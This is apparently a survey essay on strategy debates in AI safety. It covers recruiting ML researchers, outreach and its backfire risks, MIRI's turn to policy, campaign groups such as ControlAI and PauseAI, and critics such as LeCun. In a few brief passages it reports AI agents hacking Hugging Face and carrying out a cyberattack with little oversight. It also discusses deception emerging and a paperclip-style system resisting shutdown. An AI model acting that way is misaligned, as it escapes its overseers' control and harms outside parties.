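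The best reply to the dilution argument comes from *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which predicts that alignment will advance by trial and error, as deep learning has. If so, people with ML habits are the right recruits, and it is reasonable for them to work on the problems that are easiest to study. This reply would be most undermined by the "sharp left turn" that Nate Soares expects, in which a system's abilities rapidly become general while its alignment fails to keep up, breaking safety properties that held before. Years of measured improvement on weaker systems might then be of little use. Aaronson and Kokotajlo had much the same disagreement over whether deception would develop gradually.

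### Two sets of concepts

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* attributes the difficulty to people's ontologies, meaning the basic concepts they use to describe their subject. Its author, who has worked at OpenAI, recalls that even "giving an AI an instruction in natural language" used to make little sense to ML researchers. In their ontology, a researcher gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, didn't fit either. ML researchers added both ideas after language models made them hard to avoid, but the author thinks they didn't rethink their other concepts.

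The essay's main example of what can go wrong is Ilya Sutskever. The author has the impression that Sutskever moved towards alignment partly because he began to take situational awareness seriously after a talk on it at OpenAI. He then worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it can outperform the weaker one. This is an analogy for humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. The author thought the work unpromising from the start because it stayed within the ML way of thinking. A commenter remembered it as a deliberate attempt to frame alignment so that ML researchers could contribute, and said the attempt hadn't worked out. The commenter also thought the final paper mostly reflected the vision of another researcher, Collin Burns, which makes it weaker evidence about Sutskever.

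Explaining alignment in ML terms can also confuse the safety researchers who do it. They adopted the phrase "goal misgeneralisation" for systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. The author objects that the phrase implies there was a well-defined correct way to generalise, when the deeper problem is that there wasn't one. The author now thinks less of a paper that tried to explain alignment in ML terms, and considers the push by funders and others for engagement with ML "a significant mistake". In the author's view, new alignment ideas needed protection from criticism until they were strong enough to withstand it.

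The essay's author allows some exceptions, granting that ML researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better acquainted with earlier work. The author is also less sure that the argument applies to Owain Evans's concept of "out-of-context reasoning", because putting it in ML terms seems to have helped people run interesting experiments. Sheltering ideas also has a drawback that the essay hardly discusses. A promising idea that nobody can yet state clearly looks a lot like a mistaken one to the person who has it, and criticism from hostile reviewers is one of the few ways to find out which it is.

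Choosing recruits by their worry about extinction would not solve the problem either. The essay makes the same complaint about the safety community, arguing that terms such as "scheming" and "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe) are too vague to think clearly with. It says most of the important new concepts come from people at some distance from the organisations with the money and jobs. One commenter disagreed, dismissing a favoured example, research that treats models as having personas, as unfalsifiable stories. The commenter thought ordinary safety work at the companies did more good. Another thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until everyone agrees what the words mean.

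### Safety work that speeds up AI

Engineers can take what they learn on a safety project to any AI company. Safety methods can also improve products, as training on human preferences did, and the revenue can pay for larger models. Developers with no interest in safety can use whatever a safety team publishes. Broad recruitment increases these spillovers, and it makes secrecy impractical because academics need to publish.

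In a comment on *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Wentworth doubted that anyone could work out how to align a general intelligence robustly without also working out how to build one efficiently. Ruthenis replied that the dependence seems to run mostly one way. Progress on alignment advances capabilities, but progress on capabilities need not do much for alignment, or there would be no alignment problem. If Wentworth is right, a solution to alignment would be dangerous knowledge, and a small group could keep it secret for longer than a large one.

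The usual reply is that the trade is still worth making. *Agrippa's Shortform* attributes to the researcher Richard Ngo the view that it seems worth gaining one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers the community tolerates or enables. We can roughly check this view using the assumptions behind the critic's calculation about the grand strategy. With 49 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, adding one safety researcher doubles the effort on safety, while adding five capabilities researchers raises their number from 49 to 54, about 14% of a doubling. On those assumptions, the trade increases safety effort proportionally more than capabilities effort as long as capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than five to one.

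That reasoning treats all researchers as equal and doubling safety effort as worth as much as doubling capabilities. It looks much worse if the five join the few people who drive progress, or if the safety recruit turns out to be another Bob. Agrippa doesn't dispute the arithmetic but dislikes the friendly small talk about capabilities jobs that goes with it, comparing it to telling someone who makes viruses more dangerous for a living that their work sounds neat.

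### Outreach that makes things worse

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who trained as a physicist, describes a conversation that only does harm. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone accuses a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse and says he should join in opposing knowledge and progress. The researcher tells the person to leave him alone, and when somebody later brings a better argument, he ignores it because he assumes he has already heard it. The critic of the grand strategy expected a badly run campaign to have a similar effect, and added that the setting and the speaker matter as well as the argument.

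A former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab said that raising AI risk over lunch was a faux pas. It implied that work everyone cared about was harmful, for reasons far outside what they saw as their responsibilities, and it marked the speaker as one of those people from LessWrong. Another commenter, who had grown up around cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them), thought that dozens of clever and passionate advocates had made it look more fringe.

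A listener may also come away believing that AI could become the most powerful technology in history, but not that it is dangerous, so explaining the risk can also advertise the technology. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, one participant remembers the excitement when Elon Musk began paying attention to the risk, and calls the outcome "a bad surprise". Musk went on to co-found OpenAI and later started xAI. One commenter elsewhere suspects that many safety researchers have also sped up AI, because people who truly believe it can be built nearly always want to build it. Musk is a single case, though an important one, and the commenter is speculating about motives.

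The worry that outreach advertises AI's power applies mostly to new audiences. A supporter of approaching researchers at the leading labs pointed out that anyone there who might find the power tempting was already working on it. The worry is also weaker now that the biggest AI companies openly say they want to build general AI. Persuading lab researchers to quit carries a different risk, which is that the most worried would leave first and the system would be built by those who worry least. The same supporter answered that developers' private concern makes little difference if they are still accelerating the work, and that people who become concerned but stay might push their employers towards safety.

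Byrnes concludes that outreach should be done well. He wants safety advocates to treat capabilities researchers as future allies, teach clearly, and argue in good faith when the subject comes up, though he thinks they can be blunter with people who already accept the danger. He would like the top researchers to stop, at least until safety work has progressed, but he doesn't think people should directly try to make them. He also notes that reasonable people have gone through all the arguments and still put the probability of disaster below 10%. The risk of backfire is therefore a good reason to choose carefully who does the talking, but a much weaker reason to limit the number of recruits. A supporter of the grand strategy similarly proposed practising on less influential people before approaching the leaders of the field.

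*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) extends the warning to public rhetoric. It argues that telling two groups they are enemies makes them more likely to behave like enemies, even if the speaker believes the claim. Its public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would throw him away if they could. One commenter thought that calling people evil because they estimate the risk differently was driving AI researchers away. Another said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies with whom compromise is impossible. A third offered to talk kindly with any capabilities researcher about why they should stop.

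### True arguments and convincing ones

Outreach that tries to avoid offending anyone may leave out the most important part of the argument. Commenters disagreed about this in response to a small study that asked ML researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. One remarked that the researchers seemed to like arguments for safety that hardly covered the central concern. Another defended starting with uncontroversial points, because a researcher who spends a few months thinking about related topics might become more receptive to the case about extinction, or even arrive at it independently.

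The suggestion, which mentioned a type of propaganda, frightened a third reader. Techniques for making an argument convincing work equally well for false conclusions, so a community that relies on them can persuade people without being right. This reader wanted to "burn" any argument for AI risk whose strength did not depend on its truth. The defender replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and dropped the mention of propaganda. He would be happy for people who think AI is safe to use the same approach on him. He also thought directing someone's attention to a topic was more honest than pushing them to a conclusion, because it leaves them free to find any mistakes.

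Another commenter questioned the discussion's underlying assumption that the arguments are correct and only need better framing. ML researchers know a lot about these systems, and many who had heard the basic case rejected it. Someone deciding how to word the argument could easily forget to ask why they rejected it.

Some members of the safety community instead complain that their colleagues are too tactful. One essayist accuses them of letting politicians, journalists and engineers believe that the community is comfortable with ever larger models, and proposes that anyone who thinks a saner world would halt progress towards general AI should say so publicly. A commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* believes that the hostility between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes well beyond ordinary rivalry. Some plans for governing AI assume that such leaders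 can cooperate, and if everyone politely avoids mentioning the hostility, the people writing those plans may rely on cooperation that doesn't happen.

How much a recruiter should disclose depends on what the listener is deciding. A researcher who takes up adversarial robustness because the problem is interesting has lost nothing if nobody mentioned extinction, but one who gives up a career because of an argument has a real grievance if the recruiter knew its weak points and left them out. The community can also deceive itself, because if it keeps repeating the arguments that win people over, its own members will eventually hear little else. Recruiting only people who are already convinced avoids most of the salesmanship, but it also brings in fewer people likely to spot a bad argument.

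### What a convinced industry would still lack

Ruthenis called getting the AI industry to take the risk seriously "a necessary and sufficient condition for survival". Wentworth disputed that it was sufficient, because winning over the industry would only delay the danger until an outsider built an unsafe system. He also doubted that it was necessary, since a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would probably be far ahead of the industry on capabilities too. On that view, the world mostly needs a small group of the right people.

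Other readers of *Reshaping the AI Industry* considered how to stop every hobbyist with a dangerous model at home. Papers on alignment and industry standards wouldn't stop someone who ignored them. Governments or others would have to restrict access to computing power, restrict the knowledge, persuade every hobbyist, or watch people and intervene. One reader guessed that an aligned superintelligence would do the watching everywhere. Another rejected any plan that ended in universal surveillance under a few all-powerful people, and preferred to risk other routes. Anyone who hopes a small, carefully chosen group will build the first safe superintelligence has to answer this objection too, because the group would be giving itself enormous power.

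Ruthenis's answer, that an industry convinced of the risk would do the technical work itself, is the best reply to the insufficiency argument, since the industry has many more researchers than the safety community. The dilution argument could still apply, though, because thousands of new researchers would be of little use if they all worked on easy problems instead of important ones. Yudkowsky said in an interview that a pause of a few years would not be long enough to solve alignment, and that he would hope to use the time to make people more intelligent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is less pessimistic. It supports significant effort to restrain AI but rejects the idea that the safety community should more or less give up technical work to campaign for restraint. It considers a serious attempt at alignment worthwhile even if the problem is difficult, especially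 an attempt to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

### Recruits under supervision

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted a committed core to steer a much larger field. If the core went further and had every recruit work under someone who shared the fear of catastrophe, the backfire argument would be almost as strong, because most of the damage comes from people who hear the case and never join. Supervision would only partly address the worry about speeding up AI, because a supervisor can turn down a project or hold back a paper but can't control where an engineer works next. The insufficiency argument would be much weaker, since the supervisor could assign recruits to the technical problem that persuasion alone leaves unsolved.

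Dilution depends on whether supervisors can tell good work from bad, and sharing the fear of advanced AI doesn't guarantee that they can. Wentworth's Bob may well have had mentors and funders who were worried. Yudkowsky wrote that funders couldn't judge the work of his $5 million geniuses unless he evaluated everything himself, and that he lacked the stamina. He had slightly more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produced good work. Funders then wouldn't have to guess who would succeed, but someone would still have to judge whether the work was good.

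Good supervisors are also scarce. The critic of the grand strategy doubted that AI safety could absorb many people at once, partly because there were too few mentors. A supporter of the plan noted that AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had accepted 40 of 200 applicants. Insisting on close supervision therefore means accepting a small intake, at least until some recruits are good enough to supervise others.

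## The case for pressure from outside the field

People who favour outside pressure see competition between AI companies as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of good recruits. A company racing to build more powerful AI will probably train its next model even if some of its researchers have misgivings. These advocates would therefore put most of the effort into persuading voters, journalists and governments. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who asked safety researchers why they didn't publish, now also runs a campaign group. In its founding announcement, *AI is not inevitable*, he wrote that the barriers to stopping are "political, not technical".

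### Why convincing researchers may not be enough

Suppose a researcher at a leading AI company decides that her work could contribute to a catastrophe. If she quits, the company can hire someone else. If she stays and argues for delay, her manager can reply that a less careful rival would build the technology first, and may well be right. A chief executive who agreed with her would face the same competition, as well as investors who expect a return. The company might still train the next model even if everyone who worked there was worried.

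Krueger told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in machine learning, researchers who mentioned human extinction feared for their careers. He thinks this fear set back the public discussion by years.

Advocates expect public concern to have a series of effects. When newspapers and voters treat the danger as a normal subject, a researcher can mention it without sounding like a crank. Politicians who want to please their constituents have more to gain by acting, and MIRI (2024) expects more regulation as more of the public calls for it. A law would bind every company in the country, so none could justify carrying on by pointing to a domestic competitor, and a treaty could do the same for foreign competitors. An employee who called a system dangerous would then no longer be asking her employer to fall behind alone. More researchers would probably say what they think, and their support for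 the law would help keep it in place.

There isn't much evidence that public concern makes researchers more candid, and in 2023 researchers speaking out seems to have partly driven public concern. That year Krueger initiated a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it. MIRI thinks public statements like this were pivotal in getting people to take the risk seriously. Campaigners still rely on expert opinion. When MIRI's Aaron Scher made the case to the broadcaster TVW, he cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Outside advocates may not need most researchers to agree with them, but they would have much less to show politicians if none did.

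### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI turned to the public after its technical work had disappointed its leaders. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of idealised agents, and in 2017 it moved to projects that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the newer work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

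By then MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. But it had become more hopeful about the public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

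MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. It mainly addresses policymakers and their staff, their trusted advisers (especially those with national security experience), and the general public. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to. It still wants to keep arguing with technical people, because only they can hold its claims to a high standard. Until governments are ready to stop, MIRI asks them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team have since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

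Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, but the manager declined. Other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and MIRI believes many of their staff privately agree with its bleaker message. It also thinks that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that mild language could never justify the drastic measure it wants. MIRI accepts that it may be "discounted or uninvited" for a while.

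At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change and said so in a footnote to the strategy update. The dissenter thought that MIRI's real advantage in the longer run was research, and that the field most lacked strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in the labs. They expected influencing the labs and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. A reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed only in putting people off technical research.

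### Lawmakers, voters and protesters

ControlAI, a non-profit with fewer than 15 staff, appeals directly to legislators. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to draft policies against superintelligence. In the second, campaigners explain the danger to every relevant person in a country's democratic process and ask each one to take a position. The policies include a ban on deliberately building superintelligence, a ban on certain dangerous abilities such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. Before running a system, companies would also have to show that it would not use a forbidden ability.

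ControlAI began by sending unsolicited messages to British lawmakers. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 110 of them now support its campaign, that the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs become supporters. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, gives 112 supporters and more than 150 briefings. If there were exactly 150 briefings, the rate would be about 75% rather than half, so either ControlAI had briefed well over 150 people or some supporters signed without a meeting. Both counts come from the organisation itself. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a ban that a rich industry opposes. ControlAI had got somewhat further than signatures by March 2026, when one of its supporters proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligent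 AI as a national security threat.

PauseAI tries to show politicians that voters care. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that support into action. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi found one short PauseAI protest so frustrating that he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He later organised a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

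Krueger was a machine-learning researcher before he became a campaigner. He told the Canadian MPs that he discovered deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He was already worried about extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be, but he found that hardly anyone had thought about it. He later spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger now calls many of the methods in use "silly". He founded Evitable in 2025 and has kept his professorship.

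In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that there is a large risk of superhuman AI escaping human control, and that nobody should take that risk if there is any tolerable alternative. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he thinks governments could verify because so few companies are involved in producing them. He compares this to controls on nuclear weapons. He admits that those weapons have still spread, but he expects governments to find it easier to block something that nobody has built yet. He also tells potential supporters, whose votes he needs, that they don't have to believe superintelligence is possible, only that countries shouldn't fully support the companies trying to build it. Hendrycks asked for just as little agreement from academics, whose technical skills he needed for work on robustness.

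Evitable planned to spend 2026 getting its message into the press, finding partners, and making the US midterm elections a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue. Humans in Control (2026), which Vael Gates founded that January, is working towards the 2028 presidential race. Its staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead teams of their own, mostly in states that vote early in the primaries, when candidates are still forming their views. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director. The group considers political will the main thing missing, but says grassroots pressure could not produce a treaty without diplomats, policy experts and technical work on verification. It also says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and build teams that last.

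Both groups want people who have never read a safety paper, as the 2026 Transformer article on the movement's need for "normies" also recommends. John Sherman, who spent decades in television before an article by Yudkowsky alarmed him, would start from what people already dislike about AI. In the article's hypothetical Ohio family, the father worries about new AI rules at his office, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and the daughter wonders whether college is still worth it. Sherman thinks campaigners should approach the whole family, and calls such concerns "side roads" to extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with voters behind them.

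### What Google's employees won

AI workers have sometimes changed their employers' plans without a law requiring the change. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes campaigns from 2013 to 2019. The best known took place at Google, whose work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense AI programme, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter opposing the work. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract with the same department.

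Staff also wrote an open letter that year against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had kept secret. Two of the organisers complained that fighting one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and that employees could not be the only safeguard. In November 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Campaigns at technology companies against working with US immigration agencies were less clearly successful. Academics had some power too. When 50 of them boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company, the university soon said it would not work on such weapons.

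Belfield attributes much of this success to the scarcity of AI talent. At the time, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and companies struggled to replace them. In a small UK survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Google was also vulnerable because it depends on the public using its services, whereas a company like Palantir depends on a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly even after they left.

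Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested is evidence against the claim that convinced researchers can do nothing. A researcher who quits in protest is easy to replace only if someone equally good wants the job. But Google's employees asked for a fairly small concession. The company could give up one contract and keep the rest of its business, and the Pentagon could still hire somebody else. An AI company whose staff asked it to stop training frontier models would have to give up its main product. The Google campaign also needed outsiders, because bad publicity matters to a company only if its customers see it.

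Belfield expected staff to lose some of this power if the supply of AI specialists grew faster than demand, and thought a larger workforce might be less united than one whose members had all met at the same small conferences. This is awkward for people who want to recruit widely, because every programme that teaches more people to train large models makes existing staff slightly easier to replace, which slightly weakens any threat they make to leave.

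### Looking partisan and losing access

Campaigners know that they could put researchers off. Evitable warned potential donors that its work might polarise the debate or damage the reputation of the whole AI safety community. It promised careful fact-checking, no exaggerated or politically coded language, and a political balance among its staff, funders and media appearances. Those precautions apply only to Evitable, and a researcher who sees AI safety on the news may not know which group is speaking. De Simone says that climate change became a partisan issue in the US and that PauseAI US must avoid this "at all costs".

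The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects a populist campaign to drop extinction in favour of causes that attract crowds, such as stopping data centres. His concern resembles the worry that new researchers will dilute the field. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organised by then will shape the result. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy could cite this as evidence that campaigners on extinction need allies, but Leicht could equally cite it as evidence that those allies would put other causes first.

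Access to governments and AI companies is also valuable. Transformer credits people working quietly inside governments with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and some of the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies have obtained a significant share of computing power for alignment work. Those working with governments might lose their access if officials associate them with protesters. Leicht warns that respectable organisations will suffer by association with "crackpot protesters".

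Supporters of outside pressure answer that the insiders' gains did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. A large group of voters who cared about either measure would at least have made these decisions politically riskier. People also warned ControlAI about the "downside risks" of talking openly about extinction and advised it to concentrate on current issues. Alfour says they were wrong, and offers the 112 British lawmakers as proof. The lawmakers are decent evidence that politicians will still listen to someone who delivers a blunt message, but they provide little evidence about whether other safety groups, or researchers inside AI companies, had a harder time afterwards.

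Violence would do far more damage than bluntness. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, had earlier parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of frightening climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect. That is plausible, but a single attack can still put a movement in the headlines.

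### Radical flanks

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it makes the moderates look reasonable by comparison or makes the whole cause look unreasonable. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported the moderate faction more when the movement also had a radical one.

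Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* found a similar effect outside the laboratory, in a British survey. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose, and more people identified with it. Other news that week could have contributed, and the researchers also saw signs of polarisation. Moderates may gain more support if they openly criticise the radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radical ones.

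These results are somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, but the effect may be weaker for AI than for climate. The climate movement is large, and most people can tell Friends of the Earth from protesters who sit in the road. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best where the factions are that distinct. Few members of the public could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, a separate and more confrontational group, or how either differs from a research institute. The radicals in the M25 study also stood out for their tactics, whereas MIRI uses conventional means (articles, briefings and draft treaties) to make an extreme demand. The study therefore doesn't show whether MIRI's call for a worldwide shutdown makes a licensing law look moderate.

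The studies also surveyed members of the public, who had no professional stake in the dispute. Mainstream ML researchers differ because campaigners are accusing their employers, and sometimes them, of endangering everyone. A closer test for AI would be to ask oil-company engineers what they thought of Friends of the Earth before and after the protests.

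## The case that extinction warnings misdirect the field

Some critics object to the campaigners' message itself, and think the field gains nothing from recruiting ML researchers to prevent extinction or from frightening the public about it. Some of them consider the danger speculative and suspect that the warnings mostly benefit large companies. Others argue that a few donors funded a closed culture whose opinions now pass for expert consensus, or that ML researchers were already doing plenty of safety work under other names. The critics also disagree with each other about regulation. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, runs an AI start-up and fears heavy regulation, while many AI ethics researchers want governments to hold AI companies accountable for harm they already cause.

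### Yann LeCun's objection

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn about extinction, but LeCun said in an interview that the possibility doesn't worry him at all (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules in ways that keep smaller competitors out.

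His technical argument is that large language models will never properly understand the physical world because they learn mostly by predicting the next word. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a September lecture in Paris in which he said that such models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He prefers "world models", which learn from sources such as video, predict what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one with the best result. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that in 2025 his team at Meta found that one such system understood basic physics much better than several language models that could also process images, despite having far less training data.

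Other leading researchers share some of his doubts. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Davos meeting in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. But Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he evidently considers the danger real despite that gap.

LeCun also denies that an intelligent machine would want to take over. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) summarises his view that the urge to dominate comes from biological evolution rather than from intelligence. Engineers would give AI systems specific objectives and build in guardrails. He expects machines to reach the level of a rat, then a dog and only later a human, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

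The argument about dominance misses part of the safety community's worry. Bostrom's paperclip machine has no urge to dominate anyone, but it resists interference because it would make fewer paperclips if people switched it off. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the guardrails working. His criticism of language models doesn't show that they would, because he is trying to build something more capable. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he says that his company's systems might plan, anticipate the results of their actions and get "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Such a system would resemble the goal-seeking agents in early safety writing more closely than a chatbot does.

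In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without a person directing the attack. LeCun told his interviewer that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to stop a program from reaching outside systems. He called such incidents entirely preventable and said that several AI companies don't understand cybersecurity well enough. He may be right about the cause, and a break-in at one company is very far from extinction. But he is still describing an alignment failure, and companies that can't contain today's agents may also fail to build sound guardrails for stronger ones.

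LeCun distrusts both the people giving the warnings and their arguments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI system had carried out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify. Rules could plausibly have that effect, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a licence and compliance lawyers, but a university group releasing a free model probably can't. LeCun would regulate particular uses of AI but not research.

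LeCun also asks why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, keeps building a technology that he says could be catastrophic. On the social network Threads, LeCun wrote that Amodei is either dishonest or thinks only he is enlightened enough to have it. Many people in the safety community ask the same question more politely. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Amodei's motives in 2025, Amodei called the charge an outrageous lie. Fortune covered the dispute in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen* (2025).

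Commercial motives can't explain most of the warnings, though. MIRI and Krueger want governments to shut down the work that makes Anthropic money, and neither has a model to sell. LeCun has a financial interest too, since his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, partly from Nvidia, on the premise that the language-model companies are taking the wrong approach. He has also called talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk is a commercial strategy, although a scare could damage the industry and still help its biggest companies.

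*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. It answers the charge of speculation with an argument from risk management, which is that even a small probability of enormous harm justifies taking it seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. LeCun can reply that the true probability is close to zero, so the expected deaths are few. But he would need to be extremely confident of that, and it is hard to see what he knows about deep learning that Hinton and Bengio don't.

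### A closed culture and its money

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who wrote the story of the undergraduate drifting into the safety community, make a more sociological criticism. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where several of them worked, their qualitative study analysed four activities through which the community produces and spreads its ideas: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another. Careers advice can steer a newcomer towards a job on AI risk, forecasts give her a sense of how urgent the risk is, and prizes reward work on questions the community already considers important.

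Ahmed and colleagues also stress that the community's members are widely spread. A minister who consults an AI company, a university and a think tank may believe she has three independent opinions when all three advisers come from the same community. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community spread. In 2022 he paid for many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his company went bankrupt. By then, the community's ideas had reached newspapers and governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

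Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers avoid accountability. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against what it is supposed to do, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly for safety. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. MIRI would reject their account of its motives but might welcome much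 of that advice.

The history of an idea can't settle whether it is true, and the fear of AI catastrophe predates the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of catastrophe as machines became more efficient and came to dominate people. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study the safety community in depth and leave parallel ones aside, so their work can't show that it is more closed than AI ethics, which has its own conferences and shared assumptions. Nor can their work show how many mainstream researchers got their worries from the safety community.

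Their criticism is still useful when counting expert opinions. If one donor funds the forecasters, the training programmes and the researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no shared funder. This objection applies less to Hinton and Bengio because they had made their reputations long before the community had much money.

### Do people have room for two worries?

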